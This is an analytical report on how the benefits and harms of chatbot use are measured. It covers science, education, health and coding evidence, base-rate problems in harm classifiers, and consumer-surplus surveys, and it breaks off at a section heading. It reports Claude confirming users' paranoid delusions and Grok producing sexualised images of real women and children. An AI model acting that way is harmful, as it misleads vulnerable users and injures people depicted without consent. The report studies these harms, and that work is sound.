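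NPR (2026) reported on a study suggesting that AI helps researchers advance their careers and go deeper into specific questions, without necessarily benefiting science overall. For instance, if AI makes it easier to write a paper on a popular topic, more people may write one, and they can all accurately report having saved time even if the extra papers add little to science.

### Discoveries that usage data can't show

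Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) divides AI in science into models trained on scientific data, assistants that help with research tasks, and autonomous systems that make discoveries with little human guidance. Statistics on chatbot use mainly cover the assistants.

Codreanu and colleagues found more than 2,600 specialised models, for purposes such as predicting protein structures and forecasting the weather. The scientists in their survey used these models about as much as they used coding assistants. General models mostly do different jobs from specialised ones, handling analysis, coding and manuscripts. If a drug was found with a specialised model, a chatbot might therefore have helped too, but it probably didn't make the central prediction.

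OpenAI's January report sometimes blurs the difference between ChatGPT and the company's specialized models. Its subtitle credits ChatGPT with accelerating research "from biology to black holes", but its main biology case, at the longevity company Retro Biosciences, used a model OpenAI had built to design proteins. For some targets, about half of the variants it generated worked better than the natural protein. That is an impressive result for OpenAI, but it is almost no evidence of what users get from ChatGPT.

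The mathematics case is a better example of what a general chatbot can do. Ernest Ryu, who works on optimisation and later joined OpenAI, spent three evenings from 8pm to midnight with ChatGPT on an open problem about a well-known method for speeding up algorithms. The model made mistakes and hit dead ends, and Ryu corrected it until a new step made the proof possible. In a usage log, his sessions would look much like those of somebody who failed to find a proof. In *Early experiments in accelerating science with GPT‑5* (2025), OpenAI describes similar successes and warns that it chose them as illustrations and that they are "not a systematic sample".

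The strongest mathematical results of 2026 came from developers' own runs. On 6 October, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day because of a sign error. According to Mowshowitz, the company had given the model about 4,000 problems, mostly with a single prompt each. Those prompts were not counted in the consumer statistics, and if they had all been sent to ChatGPT in one day, they would have made up fewer than two in every million of that day's messages.

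These results support the promise of breakthroughs in mathematics far better than any message count could. The case is weaker for medicine. Hall reports that AI has not accelerated drug discovery or experimental biology anywhere near as much. A computer can check a proof against formal rules, but somebody has to make a predicted protein in a laboratory and test it in a living system.

### How much is schoolwork, and do students learn from it?

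Schoolwork is one of the largest uses of chatbots. OpenAI's *Learning Never Stops* (2026) reports that Americans send ChatGPT more than 460 million messages a week about classwork and homework at the peak of the school year, and more than 180 million in summer.

OpenAI doesn't give the total number of US messages for the same period, but in mid-2025 it said that Americans sent about 330 million a day, or 2.3 billion a week. Schoolwork would be 20% of that total at its peak and 8% in summer. Both shares are probably too high, because use has grown since. If Americans now send 50% more messages, the shares are 13% and 5%. These shares are consistent with OpenAI's 2025 study, in which a tenth of messages worldwide asked for tutoring or teaching, and with coursework's 12% share of Claude.ai conversations in February 2026.

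Altman, however, promised a tutor for every student, and doing someone's homework is close to the opposite of tutoring. OpenAI identified up to 70 million conversations a week in which people of all ages tested themselves. Of these, 63% included checking an answer, 51% included a request for practice, and 58% included the learner's own attempt, so even in self-testing about four in ten contained no attempt. For schoolwork in general, OpenAI says it can't yet tell how often students are practising and how often they just want a quick answer.

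Saving teachers time is another benefit cited in the report, but it accounts for far fewer messages. OpenAI counted about 1.9 million messages between 1 January and 16 July on tasks that save teachers time, such as lesson plans and progress reports. That is around 68,000 a week, compared with hundreds of millions from students. The comparison is a little unfair, because the count covers only a few kinds of task and one lesson plan may serve 30 pupils.

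Three randomised trials help to show when a chatbot improves learning:

- At Harvard, students who used a carefully designed AI physics tutor made more than twice the median learning gains of those in an active-learning class. This was an immediate gain, so it doesn't show how much they remembered at the end of the course.
- In Turkey, nearly 1,000 secondary-school students practised mathematics with ordinary GPT-4, with a version that gave hints written by teachers, or without AI. Ordinary GPT-4 raised scores during practice by 48%, but these students then did 17% worse on a test without it than those who had never had it. The hint-giving version raised practice scores by 127%, and its users did about as well on the test as students without AI.
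- In Nigeria, six weeks of tutoring with GPT-4 and a teacher's guidance improved results on a combined assessment of English, knowledge of AI and digital skills. Students who didn't attend the sessions provided the comparison, so the gain includes the effect of extra hours with a teacher.

The Turkish trial casts the most doubt on the tutoring claim, because ordinary GPT-4 is the version most like the chatbot a student would use at home. It also shows why usage data can mislead. Practice scores rose sharply in both AI groups, but neither group learned more than students without AI. A log of correctly solved problems would have wrongly suggested that the tutoring worked.

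The Harvard result shows that a tutor designed by experts for a particular course can deliver the promised benefit, at least in the short term. OpenAI accepts that general chatbot use "is not itself a learning intervention" and that results depend on students having to think, attempt and revise. In 2025 ChatGPT gained a study mode, which guides students towards an answer instead of giving it. The share of those 460 million messages sent in study mode would be more informative than the total. Better evidence may come from Estonia, where OpenAI and two universities are studying a national programme with more than 20,000 students, but there are no results on learning yet.

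### Does health advice from chatbots help?

People ask chatbots about health very often, but there is little evidence on whether this improves their health. Chatbots do very well on medical exams, but exam questions contain all the relevant facts, whereas patients have to decide what to mention.

Bean, Payne and colleagues (2025), in *Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions*, gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios written by doctors and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some participants used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would at home. When given the scenarios directly, the models named a relevant condition in 95% of cases. Participants who used the models named one in fewer than 35% of cases, and they did no better than the control group at this or at choosing the right level of care.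 Some left out important details, and others didn't take up a correct suggestion from the model.

Those models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. People may also describe their own pain more fully than an invented patient's. Still, the gap between 95% and 35% is a good reason not to treat a model's medical test scores as evidence of how much it helps users.

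The evidence is better when a professional uses the AI. OpenAI and Penda Health, which runs clinics in Nairobi, studied a tool that reviewed clinicians' notes and warned them of possible mistakes. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom et al., 2025) compared 39,849 visits with and without the tool at 15 clinics. Clinicians who had it made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, as judged by other doctors. The study found no clear difference in how many patients later said they weren't feeling better. Most people with minor illnesses recover anyway, so detecting a difference would take a very large study.

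Penda's tool calls the model through software, so its use doesn't count towards the health share of ChatGPT conversations. The public statistics therefore include a lot of health use whose effects are uncertain but omit the kind best supported by evidence.

A trial about diagnosis also leaves out much of what people want from a chatbot. Many ask what a doctor's letter means or whether a food suits their diet, and a clear explanation may be all they need. How much they benefit depends on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who would have used a search engine may save ten minutes, while someone who could not have seen a doctor might gain much more, or be harmed by trusting a wrong answer stated confidently.

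### More code, but how much more software?

Programming is a small part of consumer ChatGPT use but one of the largest uses of Claude and OpenRouter. Researchers can also compare what people produce with what reaches users most easily in programming.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered its staff to double their output with AI. The number of pull requests (proposed code changes) per developer did double. The share that the firm later reversed did not rise, so the extra changes weren't obviously worse.

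This is good evidence that AI can help programmers produce far more changes, but weaker evidence that the firm got twice as much for its money. Developers told to double their output have a reason to split one large change into two small ones, and a change can stay in the code without being useful to anyone. Because the share of changes that were reversed stayed constant, the number of reversals also doubled, along with the work of reviewing everything.

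Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. With the 180% increase, each release took more than twice as much coding activity as before. Downloads did not rise to match.

One possible reason is that code still has to pass reviews and tests, and somebody has to decide what is worth building, just as scientists still have to run their experiments. AI agents may also save their work more often, which would inflate measures of activity. And some of the extra code may go into improving existing products or into small private tools, such as a shopkeeper's script for tracking stock, which could be very useful but never appear in a count of downloads. The benefit is therefore almost certainly smaller than the 180% figure suggests, but it may be larger than 30%.

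Usage data from AI developers doesn't close this gap. Anthropic studied about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026 and estimated that the value of the typical task rose by about 25%. It estimated value by comparing tasks with freelance job postings, so a task's value is roughly what someone might have paid a freelancer to do it. But people now ask Claude Code for many things they would never have paid a freelancer to do, and those tasks may be worth much less to them than what a freelancer would charge.

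## How much use is harmful?

No major AI company seems to publish the share of its chatbot's use that is harmful. The nearest public figures cover users who show signs of a mental health crisis and conversations that could seriously distort a user's judgement, and each is less than 0.2%. Harmful use can be far more common with image tools. In early January 2026, somewhere between 41% and 65% of the pictures that xAI's chatbot Grok posted on the social network X were sexualised.

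"Harmful use" can mean three things, which need different evidence:

| Kind of harmful use | Example | Where the evidence comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Breach of a provider's rules | Someone produces spam through dozens of automated accounts | Safety classifiers, company investigations |
| Injury to the user | A chatbot agrees with a man that his colleagues are spying on him | Usage logs, clinics, lawsuits |
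| Injury to other people | Someone turns a neighbour's photograph into a sexual image | Public posts, victims, company investigations |

Use that breaks a company's rules and use that harms people overlap only in part. Anthropic's rules in 2024 banned sexually explicit writing, so an adult who got an erotic story out of Claude broke them, perhaps without hurting anybody. Someone who lets a chatbot talk them into ending a marriage may have broken no rule. A count of breaches can therefore include a lot of harmless use and leave out much of the harm.

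### Breaches of the rules

Tamkin and colleagues describe three cases of misuse that Anthropic's staff found in 2024 with Clio, the company's tool for grouping similar conversations. In one, many accounts had asked Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke the rules, but investigators concluded that the accounts were working together to produce spam. In another, a set of accounts used the same long prompt to start sexually explicit role-play. In the third, people resold access to Claude without permission, which costs Anthropic money but doesn't obviously harm anyone else.

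Anthropic also used Clio in the months before the 2024 US elections. Most of the election-related activity the company removed was general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, which is routine work for political parties but against Anthropic's rules.

The same research shows how unreliable the counts can be. Anthropic had a model rate how concerning each conversation was, then compared the ratings with its safety classifiers' flags. Averaged over groups of similar conversations, the two had a correlation of 0.71, where 1 would be perfect. The classifiers wrongly flagged people seeking help with a CV, programmers asking about network security, and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing their characters' fighting statistics. They flagged only 60% of conversations in a group about novels with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group about unrestricted role-play on sensitive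 themes. Some of the unflagged conversations may have been harmless. But if the classifiers caught only 31% of some kind of breach, the true number would be more than three times the number they flagged.

Tamkin and colleagues describe these findings as cases and don't say what share of all conversations they represent. When outside researchers studied Claude conversations in 2026, some of the resulting categories described banned activities. Anthropic shared most of these categories, and altered or removed only those that described how users got around its safeguards. Anthropic reports that this affected less than 5% of categories and conversations in each study. That figure covers only what was altered or removed, so the true rate of breaches could be higher or lower. OpenAI's regular statistics on ChatGPT break use down by topic, work, region and group of users, but not by harm.

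AI companies also publish threat reports, which describe groups they have caught using their models for purposes such as fraud, hacking and propaganda. These reports are good evidence that a kind of misuse exists, but they don't show what share of use it makes up. They cover only the cases that investigators found and the company chose to publish, and one case may involve a single account or a thousand. They also don't show how many similar groups the investigators missed. If a company describes 20 cases one year and 40 the next, misuse may have doubled, or the company may have hired more investigators. Staffing is a constraint at OpenAI, where the tiny group that goes through disturbing ChatGPT messages can't keep up with them, according to Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*.

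### ChatGPT users in crisis

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) contains the best-known figures on possible harm to users. It estimates how many users show signs of serious distress in a given week. The last column below applies its percentages to 900 million weekly users, the total in OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026).

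| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages | People a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% | 630,000 |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% | 1.35 million |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% | 1.35 million |

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, and mania is a period of abnormally high mood and energy. In the suicide row, the figure for users includes only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the figure for messages also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan.

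The rows can't simply be added, because one person can appear in several. Platformer's *OpenAI maps out the chatbot mental health crisis* reported that "millions of people" a week were sending messages that suggested emotional dependence or plans for self-harm. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users then, which puts each group at 1.2 million, as The Decoder calculated. The combined total could be from 1.2 million, if the two groups are the same people, to 2.4 million, if they don't overlap.

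These are estimates of how many users are in distress, not of how many ChatGPT has harmed. A person who writes to ChatGPT about suicide may end up worse off, may call a helpline because ChatGPT suggested it, or may be unaffected. OpenAI points out that distress exists in every society, so any product this popular will have users in crisis. Of these signs of distress, emotional attachment is the one ChatGPT is most likely to cause, but some of the attached users were presumably lonely before they started using it.

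To estimate harm, researchers would also need to know how often ChatGPT responds badly. OpenAI reported that an update had cut the rate of responses that fell short of its standards by about 65% in conversations about mental health emergencies and suicide, and by about 80% for emotional reliance, but it didn't give the rates themselves. A 65% cut could mean a fall from 20% to 7%, or from 2% to 0.7%. On deliberately difficult conversations about psychosis and similar conditions, the share of acceptable responses rose from 27% to 92%, but OpenAI warns that error rates on its tests don't represent ordinary traffic. The clinicians who judged responses for OpenAI agreed only 71 to 77% of the time, so the rate of bad responses would depend quite a lot on who was judging.

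The shares are now more than a year old, and neither OpenAI's February 2026 article nor its *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) updated them. ChatGPT's default model and its users have both changed in that time, so today's shares may be quite different.

Doctors see some of the harm that logs don't record. *"AI psychosis" appears rare but real* (Dolan, 2026) reports on a study of patients at one large medical centre whose chatbot use may have reinforced distorted beliefs. Of these patients, 61% were having their first episode of psychosis. The study covers only these cases, so the figure doesn't show how many chatbot users become ill. It may mean that people who have never had psychosis are most at risk, since they have less reason to doubt sudden new beliefs. Another possible explanation is that first-episode patients tend to be younger and use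 chatbots more.

Lawsuits also provide cases without the number of users needed to calculate a rate. A California court has combined mental health claims involving ChatGPT into one proceeding, and lawyers told it in February 2026 that they would file more. OpenAI's regular statistics exclude teenagers, but the company released its first report on their use in October. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) covered that release alongside a finding that ChatGPT's safeguards had failed to warn parents about teenagers at risk.

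### Conversations that distort a user's judgement

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), an Anthropic study of less visible harms, examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for conversations that could leave people with false beliefs, replace their moral judgements with Claude's, or lead them to act against their own values, a risk they call "disempowerment potential".

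A small model first discarded conversations where the question hardly arises, such as requests for code. It also discarded those in which the user had malicious intent, so the results cover injury to users and say almost nothing about injury to others. A larger model then rated what was left on a scale from "none" to "severe". These are the rates from Anthropic's own summary of the study:

| What the conversation could distort | Mild | Moderate | Severe |
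|---|---|---|---|
| The user's beliefs about reality | 1 in 60 | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| The user's value judgements | 1 in 70 | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| The user's actions | 1 in 47 | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

The share of conversations counted as harmful depends heavily on the severity threshold. The severe column adds up to 0.14% of conversations. Including moderate cases raises the total to 1.9%, and including mild ones as well raises it to 7.1%. Someone could quote the lowest figure to call Claude safe or the highest to call it dangerous. These totals are all slightly too high because some conversations appear in more than one row.

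Few people would call most of the mild cases harmful. They include conversations where Claude left a mistaken statistic uncorrected or someone asked whether to send a message now or later. In severe cases, Claude confirmed a user's delusions, or the user handed over decisions in many areas of life to Claude. In one group of conversations, people believed that relatives or intelligence agencies were following them. Claude supported these beliefs with words like "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN" and treated technical glitches as evidence.

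Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that people had acted on what Claude told them. In 0.048% of conversations, or about 720 of the 1.5 million, users had adopted a false belief and apparently acted on it. In another 0.018%, about 270, users had taken an action that didn't reflect their own values, typically by sending a partner or relative a message that Claude had drafted. Many of these people regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". Most of those with false beliefs expressed no regret, presumably because they still believed them.

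The paper argues that these rates are probably too low, because the study could detect harm only if the person mentioned it in the same conversation. Someone who sends a disastrous message on Claude's advice may never come back to say so.

The risk is concentrated in personal subjects. Sharma and colleagues estimate that about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle have moderate or severe potential (a chart in Anthropic's summary shows about 9.5%), compared with less than 1% of those about software development. Software was involved in about 40% of the conversations, so Claude's overall rate might underestimate the rate for a chatbot that people use mainly for personal matters, as ChatGPT could be. Emotional support alone makes up about 4.4% of the ChatGPT conversations that Rutgers University collected.

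Users' ratings are a poor guide to this kind of harm. Claude conversations with moderate or severe potential for it got more thumbs up than average. Approval fell below average when users seemed to have taken an action or made a value judgement that wasn't really theirs, but people who had adopted false beliefs and acted on them still rated their conversations favourably. This weakens the argument that a chatbot must be helping people if they like it. Among conversations that people chose to rate, the proportion with this potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025, but the cause may be a change in who gives ratings.

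### Why rare harms are hard to count

When a category is rare, even an accurate classifier can flag more false cases than real ones. OpenAI's 2025 article compares this to testing for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where a very good test may still flag more healthy people than sick ones.

A classifier's *sensitivity* is the share of harmful conversations that it flags, and its *specificity* is the share of harmless ones that it does not flag. Suppose that 0.1% of a million conversations are harmful, and that a classifier has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%.

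- It flags 900 of the 1,000 harmful conversations.
- It also flags 1% of the 999,000 harmless ones, which is 9,990.
- In total it flags 10,890 conversations, of which about 8% are harmful.

A company that reported the flagged share would put harmful use at 1.1%, eleven times too high. If it knows how accurate the classifier is, it can correct the figure:

true prevalence = (flagged share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

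Here that gives (0.01089 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00089 / 0.89 = 0.1%, which is right. The trouble is that the answer depends heavily on the exact specificity. The table shows what the same 10,890 flags would imply if the specificity were slightly different:

| Specificity | Implied prevalence |
|---|---|
| 98.9% | Below zero, which is impossible |
| 99.0% | 0.10% |
| 99.1% | 0.21% |
| 99.2% | 0.32% |

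An error of 0.2 percentage points in the specificity triples the estimate of harmful use. An error of 0.1 points the other way reduces it to zero, because false alarms alone would explain all the flags. To measure a specificity of 99% to within 0.1 points, people would have to check about 38,000 harmless conversations by hand. If they checked 1,000, the margin of error would be about 0.6 points, and the estimate would be almost useless.

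False alarms are a bigger problem when counting users than when counting messages, because each user sends many messages. Suppose a classifier wrongly flags one harmless message in 10,000, and a company counts anyone with at least one flagged message. The average ChatGPT user sends about 26 messages a week, so the classifier would wrongly flag about 0.26% of healthy users every week. That is nearly four times OpenAI's 0.07% figure for psychosis and mania. OpenAI may well have avoided this by checking flagged messages again or by requiring several signs from the same person, but it doesn't say in its article how it counted users or how accurate its classifiers are. It calls the figures initial estimates that may "change materially" as its methods improve.

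Anthropic's study has more published checks. The small model that screened conversations kept almost 90% of the relevant ones, so correcting for what it missed would raise the severe rate for false beliefs only from 0.076% to about 0.085%. The larger model's ratings were within one level of a human rating more than 95% of the time. With only four levels, this is a loose test, because a "severe" rating passes even if a person would have chosen "moderate". Moderate cases of possible false belief were about five times as common as severe ones. If the model had rated just one in ten truly moderate cases as severe, those cases would make up more than half of the severe total.

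A better way to count a rare harm is to have people, or a much more careful model, check a sample of the flagged conversations. In the example above, checking 1,000 of the 10,890 would show that about 8% are actually harmful, even if the classifier's specificity were unknown. This still leaves out the harmful conversations that the classifier missed. Estimating those requires checking conversations it didn't flag, of which only about one in 10,000 is harmful in this example.

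### Sexual images made with Grok

Outsiders could measure harmful use of Grok more directly because it posted its images in public. On X, people can reply to a photograph and ask Grok's account to edit it. In late December 2025, users began asking it to undress women and children in real photographs or put them in bikinis. The requests multiplied after 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

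*Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026), an article in *The New York Times*, reported that Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. It gives two estimates of how many were sexualised, one by the newspaper and one by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British campaign group.

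| | *The New York Times* | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Images examined | 525,000 from 1 to 7 January | Random sample of 20,000 from 29 December to 8 January |
| Method | Two AI models, with staff checking a selection | AI-assisted analysis |
| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | At least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

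The estimates differ partly because CCDH also counted men and children, while the newspaper chose a cautious method. Sampling error explains very little of the gap. CCDH classed 12,995 of its 20,000 images as sexualised, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images*, and a random sample of that size has a margin of error of less than one percentage point. The estimate of more than 23,000 sexualised images of children is less precise because CCDH scaled it up from only 101 images. Given sampling error alone, the true number could be anywhere from about 19,000 to 28,000.

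Both figures are imperfect measures of the share of images that harmed someone. CCDH counted any picture of a person in underwear or swimwear, and Particle.news' *Report Says Grok Flooded X With 3 Million Sexualized Images* notes that CCDH didn't examine the original photographs or the requests, or establish whether anyone had consented. Some people may have altered their own pictures, as Musk apparently did. But consent can't excuse the images of children, and *The New York Times* found that the women pictured included both celebrities and ordinary X users. One woman wrote "I didn't give you my permission" under a picture of herself.

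The shares were measured during a craze, so they are probably a poor guide to Grok's use over a longer period. Even if Grok had posted at its earlier rate for the rest of the year, and none of those other images had been sexualised, the newspaper's 1.8 million would have been about 11% of the year's images. That is far above any share for serious harm in the chatbot data. The figures also leave out text conversations and anything people made privately in Grok's own app.

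xAI, which owned X, did not answer the newspaper's questions. On 8 January X limited image-making through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. The following week it banned requests to that account for real people in revealing clothing, and said it had "zero tolerance" for non-consensual nudity. Grok then ignored most requests for bikinis but still dressed women in leotards and one-piece swimsuits. The restrictions did not apply to Grok's website or app, and Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* reported that the app could still undress real people.

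As a result, some of the abuse may have continued where nobody outside the company could count it. Even public posts are hard for researchers to study. In *Sexualized images on X*, written for the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, Marsh says that the problem of sexual fakes on X extends well beyond Grok, and that X blocked the group's research into it.

Some websites exist only to make or share sexual fakes of real people. Almost all of their use is harmful by design, so the relevant measure is how much they are used. Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest such forums, hosted 43,000 sexual videos of 3,800 people at its peak in 2023 and closed in 2025. Conger and colleagues use this to show the scale of Grok's output, since even the lower estimate for Grok is about 40 times as many items. Videos and still images aren't equivalent, though, and the size of a collection doesn't show how many people visited.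 Even a count of visits would be hard to interpret, because one visitor might make 50 fakes while another only looks.

The best way to measure this kind of harm may be to count the people depicted. Mr. Deepfakes had about 11 videos for each person depicted. Both Grok estimates count images, so if 50 users alter a woman's photograph, she is counted 50 times. The number of victims is unknown.

### From a share to an amount of harm

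The psychiatric emergencies in OpenAI's data affect only 0.07% of users, but that is about 630,000 people a week. Jason Nagata of the University of California, San Francisco, said in Health Tech World's *ChatGPT discloses data on users exhibiting suicidal ideation or psychosis symptoms* that a small percentage of a large user base can still be many people, and added that AI can also broaden access to mental health support.

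The amount of harm depends on more than the number of people:

harm = number of people × chance that the AI makes things worse × how much worse

Nobody has published how often ChatGPT harms or helps the 1.35 million people a week who show signs of suicidal planning. If, hypothetically, it made things worse for one in 10,000 of them and helped one in 1,000, it would harm 135 people a week and help 1,350. Rates this small are far too low to notice by reading a few hundred conversations, but whether ChatGPT does more good than harm in these cases would depend on them.

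A rare use can do more harm than a common one if the harm is severe enough. Suppose that in one week 10 million people, just over 1% of ChatGPT's users, each lose an hour to a wrong answer about a home repair, and 50 others die who would otherwise have lived another 40 years. The wrong answers waste 10 million hours, while the deaths take away about 17.5 million hours of life. The deaths would be the larger harm even if an hour of wasted time were as bad as an hour of lost life, but they would not show up in a table of usage shares because they affect less than 0.00001% of users. A single conversation that helped someone carry out a major attack could outweigh both.

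The share of a chatbot's use that is harmful doesn't measure how much damage the chatbot does. The spam accounts that Anthropic found could have produced thousands of conversations and wasted only a few seconds of many people's time. Grok's case is worse because the harmful share, the number of images and the injury to each victim were all substantial.

### What the logs miss

Most of these counts are based on single messages or conversations, but a harmful pattern may be visible only across several. Someone can divide a harmful project into requests that each look innocent, sometimes using more than one company's model. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio may miss this, and that it isn't suited to finding a single case of extreme misuse. The same problem arises when nobody means harm. OpenAI's May 2026 article describes people who show signs of distress in one conversation and, in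 another, make a request that looks harmless unless the two are read together.

OpenAI now has a model write short notes about serious risks in a user's earlier conversations, which ChatGPT can consult for a limited time. In tests of several conversations with the same simulated user, this improved the rate of safe responses by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. These results suggest that counts based on single conversations miss some of the risk in real use. They don't show how much, because they are relative gains on difficult invented cases.

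Much of the harm also happens after the conversation. A company may find a request for a convincing fake bank message in its logs without being able to tell whether the user was training staff to recognise fraud or about to steal someone's savings. Even if the company knew about the theft, it would have to work out whether the thief could have written the message without help. Victims are often the most likely to know that harm occurred, and they may never have used the chatbot.

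## How much use is of low value?

Many people who use AI would hardly miss it, but a minority would refuse hundreds of dollars to go without it for a month. When economists offered some American users $1 to give up all AI tools for a month, 44% said they would accept. Yet the survey implies that AI is worth nearly $100 billion a year to Americans, because the minority values it highly.

Whether a use has low value depends on the standard. Four are common:

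| Standard | Question | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| What users would give up | How much money would someone want in exchange for going without it? | Counts habit and social pressure as value |
| Reflection | Looking back, are people glad they used it? | Depends on memory and on how the question is worded |
| Measured outcomes | Do users end up healthier, less lonely or better informed than similar people who went without? | Leaves out enjoyment |
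| Effects on others | What does it cost or give people who had no say? | Hard to see in a company's logs |

The same use can do well on one standard and badly on another. A student who has a chatbot write an essay the night before a deadline might refuse $100 to do without it, then regret using it when they sit the exam. Someone practising Spanish with a chatbot might find it dull and accept $5 to stop, even though their Spanish is steadily improving.

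### What users would accept to go without AI

In August 2025, the economists Avinash Collis and Erik Brynjolfsson wrote in *The Wall Street Journal* that generative AI had given Americans roughly $97 billion of consumer surplus in 2024. They compared this with about $7 billion in US revenue for OpenAI, Microsoft, Anthropic and Google (quoted in Marginal Revolution, *The consumer surplus from AI*, 2025).

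The estimate comes from an online choice experiment, a method that Brynjolfsson, Eggers and Collis (2018), in *Using Massive Online Choice Experiments to Measure Changes in Well-being*, applied to digital goods. The survey offered each user a single sum, picked at random, to give up all AI tools for a month, and the user said yes or no. Collis, in *Measuring the consumer benefits of digital technologies and AI*, gives the results:

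| Offer | Users who would accept it |
|---|---|
| $1 | 44.1% |
| $3 | 49.4% |
| $7 | 53.5% |
| $20 | 57.9% |
| $55 | 71.6% |
| $150 | 72.5% |
| $400 | 87.8% |

The shares of users who would keep AI rather than accept each payment to give it up form a demand curve, and the area under it is the average value per user. Joining the points with straight lines and measuring the area up to $400 gives $98 a month. Multiplying that by 82.3 million users and 12 months gives $97 billion. By the same calculation, the 27.5% of users who would turn down $150 account for more than 90% of the total, while the 44% who would accept $1 account for less than 1%.

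Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026), in *What is Generative AI Worth?*, published newer estimates, and Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* has since added one for July 2026:

| Period | Average value per user per month | US users | Total per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $98 | 82.3 million | $97 billion |
| July 2025 | $98 | 98.8 million | $116 billion |
| March 2026 | $124.50 | 115.3 million | $172 billion |
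| July 2026 | Slightly lower than in March | Higher than in March | $183 billion |

The $97 billion figure for 2024 may be too high. Collis dates the survey behind it to the end of 2024, but Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe a smaller survey that December in which the median user wanted only $0.52. They report a median of $3.39 for July 2025, though the same paper gives $2.27 elsewhere. About half of the users in Collis's table would refuse $3, which looks much more like the 2025 survey. If it is the same survey, the $97 billion combines a 2025 valuation with the number of users in 2024.

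All the totals depend heavily on people who refused the highest offer. In March 2026, 12% turned down $500, and the calculation treats them as if $500 would have been enough. If they had all wanted $2,000, the average would be $180 higher, at more than $300. This is why Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their estimate conservative.

These figures don't measure the value of any particular use, because the survey asked people to give up every AI tool for every purpose. Someone might refuse $200 because AI helps them with one spreadsheet at work, and also make 50 pictures a month that they wouldn't miss. Giving up one chatbot would also matter much less than giving up all of them, since most people could switch to another.

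In the 2026 survey, frequent use was the strongest predictor of how much people valued AI. Compared with otherwise similar people, those who used AI to look things up were 7.4 percentage points less likely to accept an offer, and those who used it for technical help were 6.4 points less likely. The difference was 2.9 points for writing and 1.6 for images and other media, both small enough to be due to chance. This is weak evidence that people could do without image-making more easily than technical help. The survey can't establish the value of either use, because it compared people who use AI for different things.

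### Habit, pressure and hypothetical answers

People may refuse to give something up out of habit rather than because it does them good. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues tested this in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), in which 2,028 British adults talked to a chatbot for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. The researchers adjusted the model's internal activity to make some versions warmer and more relationship-seeking, and others colder.

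In the first session, people rated the warm versions of the chatbot 11 points more engaging than the cold ones on a 100-point scale, but by the twentieth session the difference was 4 points. Over the same month, people grew sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions. About 23% of participants came to want the chatbot more while liking it less, which the researchers regard as a sign of dependency. The amount of money these people would ask for to give up AI could overstate how much they benefit from it.

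Still, 45% came to both like and want the chatbot more, so habit and enjoyment often increase together. The warm versions weren't the main cause of the pattern that worried the researchers, who estimate one extra case for every 23 people given a warm version instead of a cold one. This implies that about a fifth of people showed the pattern even with a cold chatbot.

Social pressure can also make people pay for something they wish nobody had. In *Social Dynamics of AI Adoption*, Bursztyn, Imas and colleagues (2025) asked parents of teenagers how much they would pay for a three-month premium AI subscription for their child. The parents had a reason to answer honestly, because their answers could determine whether they received the subscription or money. They would pay over 60% more if 80% of other teenagers in their state used AI than if 20% did.

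Many of the same parents would have preferred that no student be allowed to use AI. They made up 44% of parents who had read only about its benefits, and 57% of those who had also read about the lower test scores in the Turkish mathematics trial. Reading about the trial made parents more pessimistic about AI's effects on learning, but barely changed what they would pay.

The choice experiment has the same problem, because each participant would stop using AI while colleagues and classmates carried on. Part of the $124.50 may therefore be compensation for falling behind them. That loss is real for the person, but it would disappear if everyone stopped. The objection is strongest for schoolwork and job applications, where people compete, and much weaker for recipes.

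People's answers may also be wrong because they never had to go through with the deal. Collis reports that valuations of Facebook were 3.5 times as high in experiments with real consequences as in hypothetical ones, so the AI figures could be too low. But people have used Facebook for many years and have friends there, so this result may not hold for chatbots. Brynjolfsson and colleagues argue that any bias probably affects every survey in the series, which would make the estimated growth more reliable than the totals.

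### Entertainment and images

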